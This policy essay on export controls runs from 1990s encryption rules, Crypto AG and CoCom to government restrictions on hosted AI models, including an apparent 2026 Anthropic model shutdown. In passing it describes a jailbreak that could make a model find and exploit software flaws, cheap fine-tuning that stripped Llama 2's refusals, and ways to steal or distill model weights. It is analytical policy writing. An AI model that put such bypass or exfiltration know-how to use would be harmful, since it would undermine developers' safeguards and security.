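Export licences were a stronger control. American law listed encryption as a munition, so anyone selling it abroad needed a licence from the State Department, and the NSA reviewed the applications. From 1992 the government quickly approved mass-market software if its keys were 40 bits or shorter. A company could sell weak encryption to everybody or maintain two versions. Netscape, which made the leading web browser, sold a version with 128-bit keys at home and one with 40-bit keys abroad. In August 1995 Damien Doligez, a French researcher, used idle computers at work to break a message encrypted by the export version in eight days.

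The export rules treated printed programs differently from the same programs on disk. In 1994 the State Department told Phil Karn, an engineer, that he could freely export a cryptography textbook with programs printed in the back, but it refused to let him export those programs on a floppy disk.

In April 1993 the Clinton administration proposed a compromise, the Clipper chip. Telephones containing it would encrypt calls with an NSA cipher that used 80-bit keys and was far stronger than DES. In return, the government would keep a copy of each chip's own key, split between two agencies. At the start of a call, the chip would send a block of data containing the key for that call, encrypted with the chip's own key. Police with a warrant could collect the two halves of the chip's key, decrypt the block and listen.

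In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, found a way to evade the Clipper chip's key escrow. The receiving chip worked only if the block of data meant to give police access had a valid 16-bit checksum. Sixteen bits allow only 65,536 values, so a user could test random blocks on his own chip until one passed, then send that one. The message would still be encrypted with the NSA's strong cipher, but the block would be useless to the police. Blaze's test device took 42 minutes on average to find a block, which was too long for a phone call but acceptable for email. He had not broken the cipher, and a longer checksum would have made his method impractical. Clipper's larger problem was commercial, because its use was voluntary and few customers, especially foreign ones, wanted a telephone whose keys the US government held.

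### How the export rules gave way

In 1991 Phil Zimmermann, a programmer in Colorado, wrote a free encryption program called Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), which combined RSA with a 128-bit cipher. Someone put it on the internet, and people abroad soon had copies. Customs officials investigated for three years whether Zimmermann had exported a munition without a licence, and prosecutors dropped the case in January 1996 without charging him. The investigation frightened Zimmermann but did not recover the copies abroad. His company later printed the source code of a new version as a set of books and shipped them legally to Europe, where volunteers scanned the pages and rebuilt the software.

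Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program he had written, but officials told him he needed a licence as an arms exporter. He sued in 1995. The district judge held that source code is speech under the First Amendment, and in May 1999 a federal appeals court agreed, by two votes to one, that the licensing rules were an unlawful prior restraint. The court then withdrew that ruling so that a larger panel could rehear the case, but the government relaxed the rules before the rehearing, and the case eventually ended. As with *The Progressive* and the hydrogen bomb, officials backed down before a higher court could settle the constitutional question.

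Foreign competition probably did more damage to the controls than either case. Researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States in 1999, at least 167 of which used strong ciphers. American companies could reasonably say that the rules cost them sales without keeping encryption from anyone. *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), a National Academies report requested by Congress, had already concluded that the advantages of wider use of encryption outweighed the disadvantages. The NSA and the FBI were still publicly defending export limits against Microsoft and others when Government Executive published *Keys to the Code* in 1997.

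The government retreated in stages. In late 1996 President Clinton moved commercial encryption from the munitions list to the Commerce Department, which let companies export 56-bit products if they promised to build in a way for the authorities to recover keys. In 1998 the department dropped that condition. From January 2000 companies could sell products with keys of any length to most of the world after a single technical review. By then the NSA itself favoured looser rules, according to *NSA's Efforts to Secure Private Sector Telecommunications Infrastructure* (2015). (The United States returned to licensing software in June 2026, this time for two AI models, as Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, describe.)

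### Weak ciphers that outlasted the rules

While the export rules were in force, programmers built web software that could fall back on export-grade encryption when connecting to a foreign client or server. Many servers still supported this option 15 years after the rules ended.

In March 2015 researchers announced an attack called FREAK. An attacker between a browser and a website altered the opening messages, in which the two agree on a cipher, so that the site offered an export-grade RSA key of 512 bits. (RSA keys have to be much longer than DES keys because there are faster ways to break them than trying every possibility.) A bug made many browsers accept the weak key, which the attacker could then break in a few hours with about $100 of rented computing. More than a third of secure websites, including the NSA's, were vulnerable at first.

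Logjam, announced that May, was a similar attack on the key-exchange method that Diffie and Hellman had invented. About 8 per cent of the million most popular websites were vulnerable. Because so many of them used the same prime number, the researchers could do a week of calculation once and then break each connection in about a minute. Vermeer (2024) adds a later case in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*. In 2023, researchers found weaknesses in a radio standard used by emergency services, and an export-grade option was again part of the problem. Nobody knows how many criminals or spies exploited any of these weaknesses, but the weaknesses left Americans as well as foreigners exposed long after the policy could have brought any benefit.

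### The company that sold rigged machines

While the NSA was arguing with professors, the CIA was selling encryption to foreign governments through Crypto AG, a Swiss company that was one of the world's main makers of cipher machines. The CIA and the BND, West Germany's foreign intelligence service, secretly bought the company in 1970 for about $5.75 million. The NSA helped design machines that looked secure but that it could break. More than 120 countries bought them over the years. *The Washington Post* and the German broadcaster ZDF revealed the arrangement in February 2020, using leaked internal histories from the CIA and the BND.

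The operation produced a great deal of intelligence. According to the *Post*, about 40 per cent of the foreign government messages that the NSA decoded at one point in the 1980s came from the machines. The Americans read Iranian traffic during the hostage crisis of 1979 to 1981 and passed Argentine messages to Britain during the Falklands war. The Soviet Union and China never bought the machines, so Washington learned little directly about its two main adversaries. Much of this comes from the CIA's own account of a success and should be treated with some caution.

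Crypto AG sold governments weak encryption that looked strong. This presumably kept some of them from looking for secure systems, though it did not stop encryption from spreading. The approach worked only while reliable alternatives were scarce and buyers could not judge quality for themselves. Some NSA officials recognized this in 1977, when they argued for ignoring academic cryptographers altogether because a public dispute might prompt poorer countries to buy better machines.

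Some of the harm fell on the company's staff. In 1992 Iran arrested Hans Bühler, a salesman who knew nothing of the arrangement, and held him for nine months. Press reports in the following years came close to the truth, and several countries suspended their contracts, though Iran soon resumed buying. The BND sold its share in 1993, fearing exposure. The CIA kept its share until 2018. By then good encryption was available free in ordinary software, and the business was worth much less to the agency.

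### Whether the delay was a success

The export controls may look like a success to the NSA, especially if it expected strong encryption to spread eventually. American companies could not freely export strong encryption until 2000, more than two decades after Diffie and Hellman published in 1976, and during that time the agency went on reading a large share of the world's traffic. Vermeer thinks the policy very likely limited the global spread of strong encryption, although motivated users, who may have mattered most, could still get it. Inman says that less foreign traffic was encrypted than the agency had projected and that the harm was smaller than he had feared.

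But the controls were probably not responsible for all of that time. Inman's own explanation is that "there was no demand" for encryption outside governments, even when good systems were on sale. Use also stayed low after the controls ended. Encrypted pages didn't make up more than half of those loaded in the Firefox browser until early 2017. The licences probably mattered most between about 1994 and 2000, when the web had created millions of potential users and their browsers came with 40-bit keys. That suggests the licences caused a delay of perhaps five years, and that indifference and inconvenience caused much of the rest.

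Inman has also changed his mind about what the delay was worth. He told Stanford Magazine that he would now want to know how quickly researchers could supply encryption to protect companies' secrets, and cited the theft of design data for the F-35 fighter. The NSA seems to have changed its mind too. Bomgardner's *Non-Secret Encryption* records that the agency admitted Diffie to its Cryptologic Hall of Honor in 2020.

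### Bird flu papers and hacking software

Governments have since faced similar disputes in other fields. In 2011 Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, both with American funding, separately altered H5N1 bird flu so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers usually use as a stand-in for people. In December the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, recommended that *Science* and *Nature* publish the results without the details needed to repeat the work. Flu researchers agreed to pause such experiments while the dispute continued.

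Health officials in countries with H5N1 outbreaks had a good claim to the missing details, but nobody had a workable system for sharing them with those officials alone. In March 2012 the board looked at revised papers and reversed itself, unanimously for Kawaoka's and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's. The Dutch government made Fouchier apply for an export licence before he could send his paper to *Science*, which he did under protest. Both papers were out by the end of June. The dispute delayed them by several months and publicised the work far more widely than the papers alone would have. Unlike the cryptographers' review, this one began after the researchers had finished their work and described it to colleagues, so little of it was still secret.

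The dispute over hacking software began with an attempt to protect human rights. European companies had sold spyware to governments that used it against dissidents. In December 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 41 exporting countries that had succeeded CoCom, agreed to require export licences for products that create, deliver or control "intrusion software". The drafters left the intrusion software itself uncontrolled so that a victim would not need a licence to carry an infected phone across a border, but they did control the technical knowledge needed to develop it.

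Security researchers need the same knowledge to find and fix flaws. When the Commerce Department proposed its version of the rule in May 2015, they objected that they might need a licence before telling a foreign software company about a flaw in its product. The department received more than 250 comments, most of them hostile, and withdrew the proposal. In 2017 the Wassenaar countries added exemptions for reporting flaws and responding to attacks. The control has had some effect in Europe, where Italy used its licensing powers in 2016 to restrict the exports of Hacking Team, a spyware maker. It could not stop the spread of stolen tools, such as the NSA hacking tools that appeared online in 2016 and 2017. The United States issued its own rule in October 2021, almost eight years after agreeing to the control.

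## Controlling access to AI models

After someone put Phil Zimmermann's encryption program on the internet in 1991, American officials could not recall it. By contrast, the companies that make the strongest American AI models keep them on their own computers and sell only the outputs, so they can cut off one customer, or all of them, within hours. The US government relied on this ability in June 2026, when it made a company withdraw two models worldwide.

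### How a model's abilities spread

A model consists mainly of its weights, the numbers set during training. Customers of a hosted model never receive the weights. They send questions (prompts) through a website or app, or from their own software through an API, which lets one program use another. The company's computers run the model and return an answer. This remote access may still give a hacker enough help. A government can order the company to check its customers, turn some of them away or switch the model off.

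Anyone who has a model's weights can run it without its maker and remove its safeguards. Some companies publish their weights, and thieves may steal others. In 2023 the researchers Simon Lermen, Charlie Rogers-Smith and Jeffrey Ladish spent less than $200 on extra training for Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta, after which it refused almost no harmful requests. A government can restrict publication beforehand, demand better security or prosecute a thief, but it cannot recall weights that have already been copied.

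Distillation lies somewhere between the two. A developer sends a model many questions and trains another model on the answers, which copies some of the first model's ability without needing its weights. This looks much like ordinary customer use to the company that runs the model, so governments depend heavily on the company to notice it.

### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, first offered its Mythos model only to a selected group. According to Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, it then released Fable, which had the same underlying abilities but more safeguards, to the general public.

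Soon after Fable 5 came out, a researcher at Amazon found a jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the finding to the government, according to *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026). The worry was that hackers could use the jailbreak to make the model find unknown software flaws and write working code to exploit them.

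On 12 June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, signed a letter to Anthropic requiring a licence before any foreign person, anywhere in the world, could have access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. This included foreigners living in the United States, among them Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic replied that it could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, and shut both models down for everyone. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the letter to the press the next day.

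The two sides disagreed about why this had happened. A senior administration official blamed the company's "recklessness" in handling the jailbreak, which he said had damaged the government's trust (Lawrence 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Politico reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted requests to take Fable off the market voluntarily. In July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control office, told a House committee that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks. He would not say whether Jassy had contacted the White House.

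Anthropic agreed that the government should be able to "block unsafe deployments", but wanted this done under a statute, through a fair, transparent process based on technical facts. It said the letter did not meet that standard. It also said the same jailbreak worked on models that had been on sale for months. If so, hackers could still get some of the same help from those models after the shutdown. But a jailbreak is more dangerous in a model that is better at hacking, and the government was worried about what these two models could do.

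On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, which allowed "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos 5. The partners were more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, some of which run or defend critical infrastructure. Fable 5 remained unavailable. The same day, another AI developer said it was limiting its newest models to a small group of partners at the government's request.

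The Commerce Department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, after a review (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Anthropic promised to let federal officials test its frontier models before release, and said it would work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks. Lutnick wrote that the two weeks of work had ensured Fable's "alignment" with American interests.

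The directive took the models away from every user in the world in about a day, which no encryption export rule had ever done to a product. The method was also crude. The government wanted to keep the models from foreigners, but Americans lost them too, including organisations that were using Mythos to defend their networks. Nobody has published evidence that the shutdown stopped an attack. The promises Anthropic made to get the 18-day shutdown lifted may matter more than the shutdown itself.

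### Is an answer an export?

The Commerce Department got this result without having to prove its legal case, which looks weak. Its letter was an "is-informed" notice, by which officials privately tell one company that it needs a licence for something that otherwise wouldn't need one. The letter cited two powers. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and the department's regulations cover goods that might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, such as China and Russia. But the letter applied to all foreign people, including Canadians. In *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the law firm Mayer Brown found no precedent for this.

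It is harder to say whether anything was exported. The regulations treat the "release" of technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country, called a deemed export. An engineer in California who shows a controlled blueprint to a Chinese colleague, for example, has made a deemed export to China. But someone who asks Fable a question sees only the answer, not its weights, design or source code.

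The department's earlier positions weaken its case. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, which were still on its website in June, it said that using software remotely was not an export if no code or technology was transferred. In a 2016 rule, it added that "merely seeing an item briefly" is not necessarily a release, and neither is potential access. Congress was also considering a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, to give the department power over remote access to controlled items, which suggests that the department did not already have that power.

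The government's best reply is that if a foreign laboratory can copy a model's abilities by questioning it, a process called distillation, then access may amount to handing over the technology slowly. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* rejects this argument by comparison with ordinary software. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and a computer runs a translated version called object code. With enough work, an expert can recover something like the source code from the object code, yet the regulations expressly exclude object code from deemed exports. The article concludes that the possibility of distillation likewise should not make access to a chatbot a release.

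Another theory, from the law professor Alan Rozenshtein, concerns a model's individual answers instead of the model itself. An answer containing information necessary to build a controlled item might be controlled technology, and the company has plainly released it to the user. This theory seems more promising because it fits the actual danger. But it would support a rule against particular answers, and the June letter restricted two whole models without naming any controlled item they would help someone build.

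The government could have used its sanctions powers, which already cover some cloud services sold to Russia. But those powers have an exception for "informational materials", and a company could argue that a model's answers qualify. Restricting those answers could also raise a free-speech problem similar to the one Daniel Bernstein raised about encryption controls in the 1990s.

On 23 June one customer, Legion LegalTech, sued in a federal court in Washington to cancel the directive (Stanciuc (2026), in *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown*). Legion is an American company with developers in Canada, and it had built its product on Fable 5. It claimed a contractual right to the model and said that the government had exceeded its powers under the 2018 Act and other laws, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). The Commerce Department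 lifted the controls a week later. No ruling has been reported, and the judge may decide that there is nothing left to rule on. As in the *Progressive* and Bernstein cases, the government gave way before a final ruling, so officials can use the power again.

### Who checked the decision

An ordinary application for an export licence goes to the State, Defense and Energy departments as well as Commerce, but the June letter did not. Kessler told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that is-informed letters do not need the same process (S&P Global, 2026). He also said that his own office had not done the technical assessment, and that this was the job of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a separate part of the Commerce Department.

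There is a case for one department acting alone, because four might take weeks to agree and a jailbreak can spread in hours. But the other departments could have raised some obvious objections. Energy and Defense might have asked what would happen to American organisations using Mythos to find flaws in their own systems. The government restored Mythos to many such users two weeks later. Members of both parties complained. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected to making policy by private letters to single companies, and Keith Self, a Texas Republican, asked whether Congress should examine the office's policies before paying for more enforcement. Kessler answered that he did not think more regulation meant more national security.

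Mayer Brown suggests a more orderly method, in which the department would use export law's temporary category for newly sensitive items to publish the technical features that make a model a concern. Every developer would then know in advance whether it needed a licence. But such features are hard to define, because a model that is good at repairing software will usually be good at breaking into it.

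### A voluntary review with a threat behind it

Ten days before the letter, President Trump had signed Executive Order 14409, which directed federal agencies to create a voluntary scheme in which developers could give the government a model up to 30 days before release. Officials would test the model and help choose trusted partners for early access.

The directive put pressure on companies to cooperate, although cooperation was nominally voluntary. At the July hearing Ami Bera, a California Democrat, asked whether the government could make the next company come forward. Kessler replied that companies now knew his office had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the order. A developer with billions of dollars of sales at stake is unlikely to test in court whether the office has that power.

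By mid-October the administration had a framework but had not published it. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner 2026) calls it a de facto licensing system for AI models and notes that outsiders could not tell which models it covered, who had access to the framework, or whether it stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question matters to allies such as Britain, whose AI Security Institute tests American models and can warn British banks and hospitals about a dangerous model only if it is given access to that model.

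Government testing of AI models resembles the NSA's voluntary review of cryptography papers in the 1980s, though the terms of that review were public and cryptographers could ignore the agency's advice. Model developers have less freedom to refuse, but they have more to gain because government testers may find a flaw before customers do.

### China's draft rules

China has also begun to consider controls on AI models. In July 2026 its Ministry of Commerce asked Alibaba, ByteDance, Zhipu and other companies about limiting foreign downloads of their model weights. Officials also wanted to stop Western firms from buying promising Chinese start-ups. Foreign customers could still have used the models remotely, according to OODA Loop's *China weighs tighter export controls on AI models and chips*.

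On 16 October, China's Ministry of Commerce (2026) and its science ministry proposed adding 40 technologies to the country's catalogue of banned and restricted exports, in Announcement No. 48. Of these, 23 concern AI, under the headings of large models, agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves), computing clusters and information processing. The rest are in medicine and solar power. The public had until 15 November to comment.

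A registration requirement took effect immediately. Until the final catalogue is in force, companies must register with the ministry before they export anything on the draft list, including under deals already under way. The requirement covers sales of a technology to foreigners, licences for its use abroad and foreign takeovers of its owner. Registration does not stop an export, but the form gives the ministry a record of what is leaving, who is receiving it, in which country, for what purpose and at what price.

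The draft is milder about weights than the July talks suggested. It leaves out technology that is already public through open-source release or academic papers. For new open-source releases it promises automatic licences, which the ministry says will come through almost as soon as a company applies. Xie and Huang (2026), writing for the state news agency Xinhua, report how the ministry would treat the main ways of selling a restricted model abroad:

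| What the Chinese company does | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Answers foreign users through an API, website or app | Outside the controls |
| Sells online software built on the model | Outside the controls |
| Puts a lightweight version on users' own devices | Outside the controls |
| Installs the model on its own cloud abroad | Licence needed, but can be automatic |
| Installs the model locally for use abroad | Licence needed |

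The ministry says that answering a prompt does not export the model, whereas Lutnick assumed in his letter that it does. China's position lets its companies keep selling access to foreigners while the technology stays in China, but it also lets foreign hackers use hosted Chinese models without a licence.

The strictest rules concern hacking. China would ban the export of AI technology that generates and mutates malicious code, and would require a licence for AI that helps to find software flaws. In answers published by Phoenix (2026), a spokesperson said such tools could harm China and other countries if terrorists or other hostile groups got them, and that most of the listed items have specific technical thresholds. The effect of the rules will depend heavily on those thresholds, because any general model that writes good code can write some malicious code. A low threshold could restrict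 models that companies now give away, while a high one might restrict hardly anything.

The automatic licences may be more important than they look, because companies would get used to telling the ministry before they publish a model, and the ministry could later start refusing. For now, China has strong reasons not to refuse, since free weights have helped its companies win users abroad, as TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology* describes.

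### The gap that open models close

American controls on hosted models are most useful while nobody can download an equally capable model. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models matched the best closed ones after about three months on average. A year earlier, it had estimated the lag at about a year. Separately, it estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. These figures come from benchmark scores, which may understate the lag because developers can tune a model to do well on familiar tests. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI introduced in July 2026, added to the signs that the gap was narrowing.

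A lag of three to seven months is short compared with the delay from encryption controls, which may have been about five years, but it can still be useful. If a new model is good at finding flaws in software, its maker can give defenders access first, so that they can repair some of the flaws before attackers have a similar model. That was the reason for giving Mythos to selected organisations first. The advantage disappears if the defenders lose access as well, as they did for two weeks in June.

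Governments have mostly chosen not to restrict open weights. In January 2025 the Biden administration made a rule that would have required licences to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. It exempted published weights. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. Reddie finds the exemption ironic, because nobody can contain open models after release. But there were sensible grounds for it. Researchers and small companies rely on open models, American restrictions would not bind Chinese publishers, and a ban on publishing weights would invite the same free-speech challenge as the ban on publishing encryption code.

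### Stealing the weights

A company can keep a model's weights closed only if it can protect them. In February 2023 Meta offered its first LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week somebody had posted the weights on an internet forum. In January 2024 an employee at a customer of Mistral, a French company, leaked one of Mistral's models. Both companies had given copies to outsiders, so neither leak required a spy. The makers of the strongest models now try to avoid sharing copies.

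The files containing a model's weights are large but manageable. Moonshot's Kimi K2, from 2025, has about a trillion weights. At one byte each, they would take up a terabyte, which fits on a cheap portable drive. A connection carrying a billion bits a second could send them out in a little over two hours. If the company limited all outgoing traffic to ten million bits a second, the theft would take about nine days, and its security staff would have a better chance of noticing.

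Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, made the best-known study of the problem, *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). They listed 38 ways to steal weights, from bribing an employee to planting faulty hardware, and defined five levels of security according to the attacker that a company could probably withstand:

| Level | Attacker | Rough size of the attack |
|---|---|---|
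| 1 | Amateur | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal gang or insider | Ten experts, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | Leading state agency, routine operation | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| 5 | Leading state agency, top priority | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

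The top two levels matter most to national security agencies, because the most likely buyers and thieves of a frontier model include other states. Companies have aimed lower. In May 2025 Anthropic introduced stricter protections for its strongest model, including limits on outgoing traffic and a rule that two people must approve some kinds of access. It said that these should stop criminal groups and most other non-state attackers, but did not claim that they would stop sophisticated insiders or a state programme aimed specifically at Anthropic. This is roughly the third level, with a weakness on insiders. The standard sets out the company's aims and does not show that the protections would withstand an attack.

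Intelligence agencies could help protect AI models, because they know how foreign services break into networks. RAND's team expected protection against the most capable attackers to need several more years of investment. Such protection would also slow research, as Groves's compartmentalization did in the Manhattan Project. A company in a close race has little reason to accept that unless its rivals must do the same, which is a fair argument for a government standard. A thief would still need a good number of advanced chips to run a stolen model for many users, but could rent them.

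### Copying by asking

A rival that cannot steal a model's weights can try distillation, which means training its own model on the other model's outputs, and this works well. In January 2025 the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek published a comparison of two ways of training the same mid-sized open model. Trial and error brought the model to 47 per cent on a difficult American school mathematics contest. Training on about 800,000 examples, mostly worked solutions from DeepSeek's much larger R1 model, brought it to 73 per cent, close to R1's own score of 80. DeepSeek could see R1's full reasoning because it was copying its own model. American companies usually hide most of their models' reasoning, partly to make such copying harder.

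That same month, OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had used OpenAI's answers for training. Anthropic made a more detailed accusation in February 2026, saying that three Chinese laboratories had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, which it does not sell in China. By its count, MiniMax held more than 13 million of these, Moonshot 3.4 million and DeepSeek 150,000. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to it within a day.

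Those numbers measure how hard the laboratories tried, not how much they gained. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges are fewer than a fifth of the examples in its own experiment, and all three laboratories have skilled researchers who could have made much of their progress without Claude. Anthropic also has an interest in the argument, because it competes with these companies and wants tighter controls on chip sales to China. Even so, a company would be unlikely to run thousands of false accounts for something it did not find useful.

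Companies whose models are distilled have little legal recourse. American copyright protects work by human authors, so it mostly doesn't cover a model's answers. A company can sue for breach of its terms of service, but collecting damages from a laboratory in Beijing would be difficult. Officials could put the laboratories responsible on a trade blacklist, or help American companies share the signs of a distillation campaign, so that when one company closes an account, the people behind it do not simply open one with another.

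Stricter identity checks would be the most direct remedy, and they would also help companies tell which customers are foreign. Anthropic could not do this in June, so it cut off everyone, including Americans, to obey the Commerce Department's letter. But such checks put off honest customers, and a determined laboratory can pay people with genuine identity documents to open accounts.

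## Export controls on equipment during and after the Cold War

Keeping a machine from a rival is in some ways easier than keeping a secret or an AI model from one. A machine cannot be sent over the internet, and a large one needs a ship, a crane and usually the maker's engineers to deliver and install it. But several countries may make the same machine. If one government bans a sale by itself, the order often goes to a foreign competitor, so the important attempts at control have been joint. The largest was the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, through which Western governments restricted sales to the Soviet bloc from 1949 to 1994.

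### How CoCom worked

CoCom met in Paris and was not based on a treaty. Its 16 members in the mid-1980s were Japan and every NATO country except Iceland. They agreed on three lists of goods, covering arms, nuclear equipment and dual-use items, and each government licensed its own exporters. A government could approve sales of less sensitive dual-use items to the Soviet bloc by itself. To approve a sale of anything more advanced, it had to ask the other members for an exception, and any of them could refuse. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979, the members agreed to make no more exceptions for the Soviet Union.

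The most thorough outside review of the system is the National Academies' *Balancing the National Interest* (1987). Its panel saw classified evidence and included two former NSA directors, Lew Allen and Bobby Ray Inman. The chapter on CoCom, *An Assessment of the Multilateral Export Control System*, accepts that adding an item to the list had to require unanimity, since a control does little if one supplier rejects it. But removing an item also required unanimity, so one government could keep an obsolete product on the list, and the others would then enforce the rule half-heartedly.

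The controls were weakest on sales to third countries. A trading company in a neutral country could order a computer and send it on to Leningrad. To prevent this, a licensing office could ask the buyer's government for a certificate promising not to re-export the goods, or make an end-use check by sending someone to see whether the goods were where the buyer had said they would be. Few members apart from the United States made such checks. The United States also required foreign buyers to get its permission before reselling American goods, but most of its allies saw this as an intrusion on their sovereignty and refused to help enforce it.

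### The Farewell documents

In 1981 French intelligence obtained about 4,000 KGB documents from Vladimir Vetrov, a colonel it code-named Farewell. Vetrov evaluated the Western technology that Soviet spies collected, so his papers covered both what they had obtained and what they had failed to get. In *The Farewell Dossier*, Gus Weiss describes how the material reached the White House, where he worked. In 1985 the Office of the Secretary of Defense released many Soviet figures of this kind in *Soviet Acquisition of Militarily Significant Western Technology*.

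Under the Soviet collection programme, designers in 12 weapons industries sent requests to the Military Industrial Commission, which set a spending limit for each item and assigned it to the KGB, military intelligence, the trade ministry or another collector. One request offered more than 50,000 roubles for documents on the control system of the American space shuttle.

Between 1976 and 1980 Soviet collectors fully satisfied more than 3,500 requests. The Pentagon estimated that they filled about a third of requests each year, but Weiss says the KGB's technology branch filled two-thirds to three-quarters. Both figures may be right, because unfilled requests stayed on the list. If collectors filled a third of the outstanding requests every year, they would have filled about 70 per cent of any year's batch after three years. On that reading, the controls and other defences mostly delayed Soviet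 acquisition of the technology.

Soviet ministries calculated that the programme saved them 1.4 billion roubles in research costs over the five years, or roughly $2.2 billion at the Pentagon's conversion rate. Documents on the radar of the American F-18 fighter saved about five years of development. Soviet managers had reasons to exaggerate, but the Pentagon thought the totals conservative, partly because they left out capital costs. The programme was still expensive. The commission set aside about half a billion roubles a year for purchases, more than the ministries recorded saving, though it may not have spent all of that, and a better radar is worth more to an air force than the research it saves.

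These figures are weaker evidence about CoCom than they appear. Intelligence services supplied about 90 per cent of the items that the Soviets valued most, often by stealing papers, which export licensing does not prevent. According to Weiss, the documents badly damaged this spying effort, because Western governments used them to expel or expose about 200 Soviet intelligence officers and their sources.

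A separate Soviet programme, which bought production equipment through middlemen, shows CoCom's own failures more clearly. From the early 1970s to the early 1980s, it obtained more than 2,500 major pieces of equipment for making microelectronics, though some were not under export controls. The Pentagon identified over 300 firms in more than 30 countries that took part in such diversions.

### The Toshiba and Kongsberg sale

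The best-known breach of the CoCom rules involved machines that shape ships' propellers. A smoother, more precisely curved propeller makes a submarine quieter and harder to find. CoCom banned the sale of milling machines that could move the cutting tool and the workpiece along more than two axes at once.

In April 1981 Toshiba Machine, a Japanese company, agreed to sell the Soviet Union four nine-axis machines for $17.4 million. Each was two storeys high and could shape a propeller 30 feet across, according to King's College London's *The Toshiba Kongsberg Case*. The company told Japan's trade ministry that the machines were a simpler model for a civilian customer. Kongsberg Vaapenfabrik, a Norwegian arms maker, supplied the computer controls, and its employees restored the machines' full abilities after they arrived in Leningrad. In 1984 Toshiba Machine sold four smaller machines, described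 as "drilling machines", for $10.7 million, and the ministry again raised no questions, The Christian Science Monitor reported.

The ministry had relied on the exporter's description, although inspecting the machine, which weighed more than 200 tonnes, could have revealed what it was. CoCom learned of the sale only because a former employee of one of the trading companies involved wrote to it in December 1985. American officials suggested that a new generation of anti-submarine equipment would cost about $30 billion (U.S. Naval Institute, *World Naval Developments*, 1987), more than a thousand times the value of the two sales.

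The machines probably did not cause most of that expense. The Victor III submarine, which was quieter than earlier Soviet boats, entered service in about 1978, years before the machines arrived. John Walker, an American naval officer who spied for Moscow until 1985, may also have alerted the Soviets to how easily the US Navy could hear their submarines. The Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba* reported the company's claim that the Soviet Union already had French equipment for making submarine propellers, though Toshiba had an interest in saying so. The new machines could still have helped the Soviet navy make quiet propellers faster and more consistently.

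A Tokyo court convicted Toshiba Machine and two executives in 1988, but the fine was only about $16,000. The American response cost the companies more. Congress banned imports from Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg's trading arm for three years, and stopped federal agencies from buying most products of Toshiba Machine's parent company, Toshiba. Japan and Norway had already strengthened their export laws by then, according to papers in the CIA (1987) archive.

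### Why Soviet computing fell behind

In 1977 Time reported that Western experts thought Soviet computing was three to ten years behind America's. In 1987 the National Academies' *Balancing the National Interest* put the lag in most dual-use technology at five to ten years and reported no sign that it was closing. Roald Sagdeev, who had been Mikhail Gorbachev's science adviser, wrote in 1994 that Soviet computers and microelectronics had trailed by 15 years. By contrast, the Pentagon's 1985 paper said that diverted equipment had cut the American lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years to 4–6. These estimates cover different technologies, and the Pentagon was arguing for tighter controls, so the safest conclusion is that the Soviet Union stayed well behind and may have lost ground.

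The controls seem to have mattered most for the largest computers. In March 1974 President Nixon approved a policy, which Weiss had helped write, that allowed somewhat more powerful machines to go to Communist countries but banned the most powerful. In 1977 the Carter administration blocked the sale of a $13 million Cyber 76, which the Soviets had been trying to buy for three years. Weiss, citing Sagdeev, says the Soviets never built a supercomputer of their own or stole the design for one.

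Elsewhere, Soviet planning probably did more damage than CoCom's controls. The CIA's *Longer Leadtimes* examined why Soviet factories were so slow to use the Western technology they imported. No single body oversaw a purchase from start to finish. Officials discouraged factory managers from talking to the foreign supplier, so workers often installed the equipment badly. CoCom can't have caused these delays, because the factories already had the goods. Defence and energy projects usually got special treatment and put their imports to use promptly.

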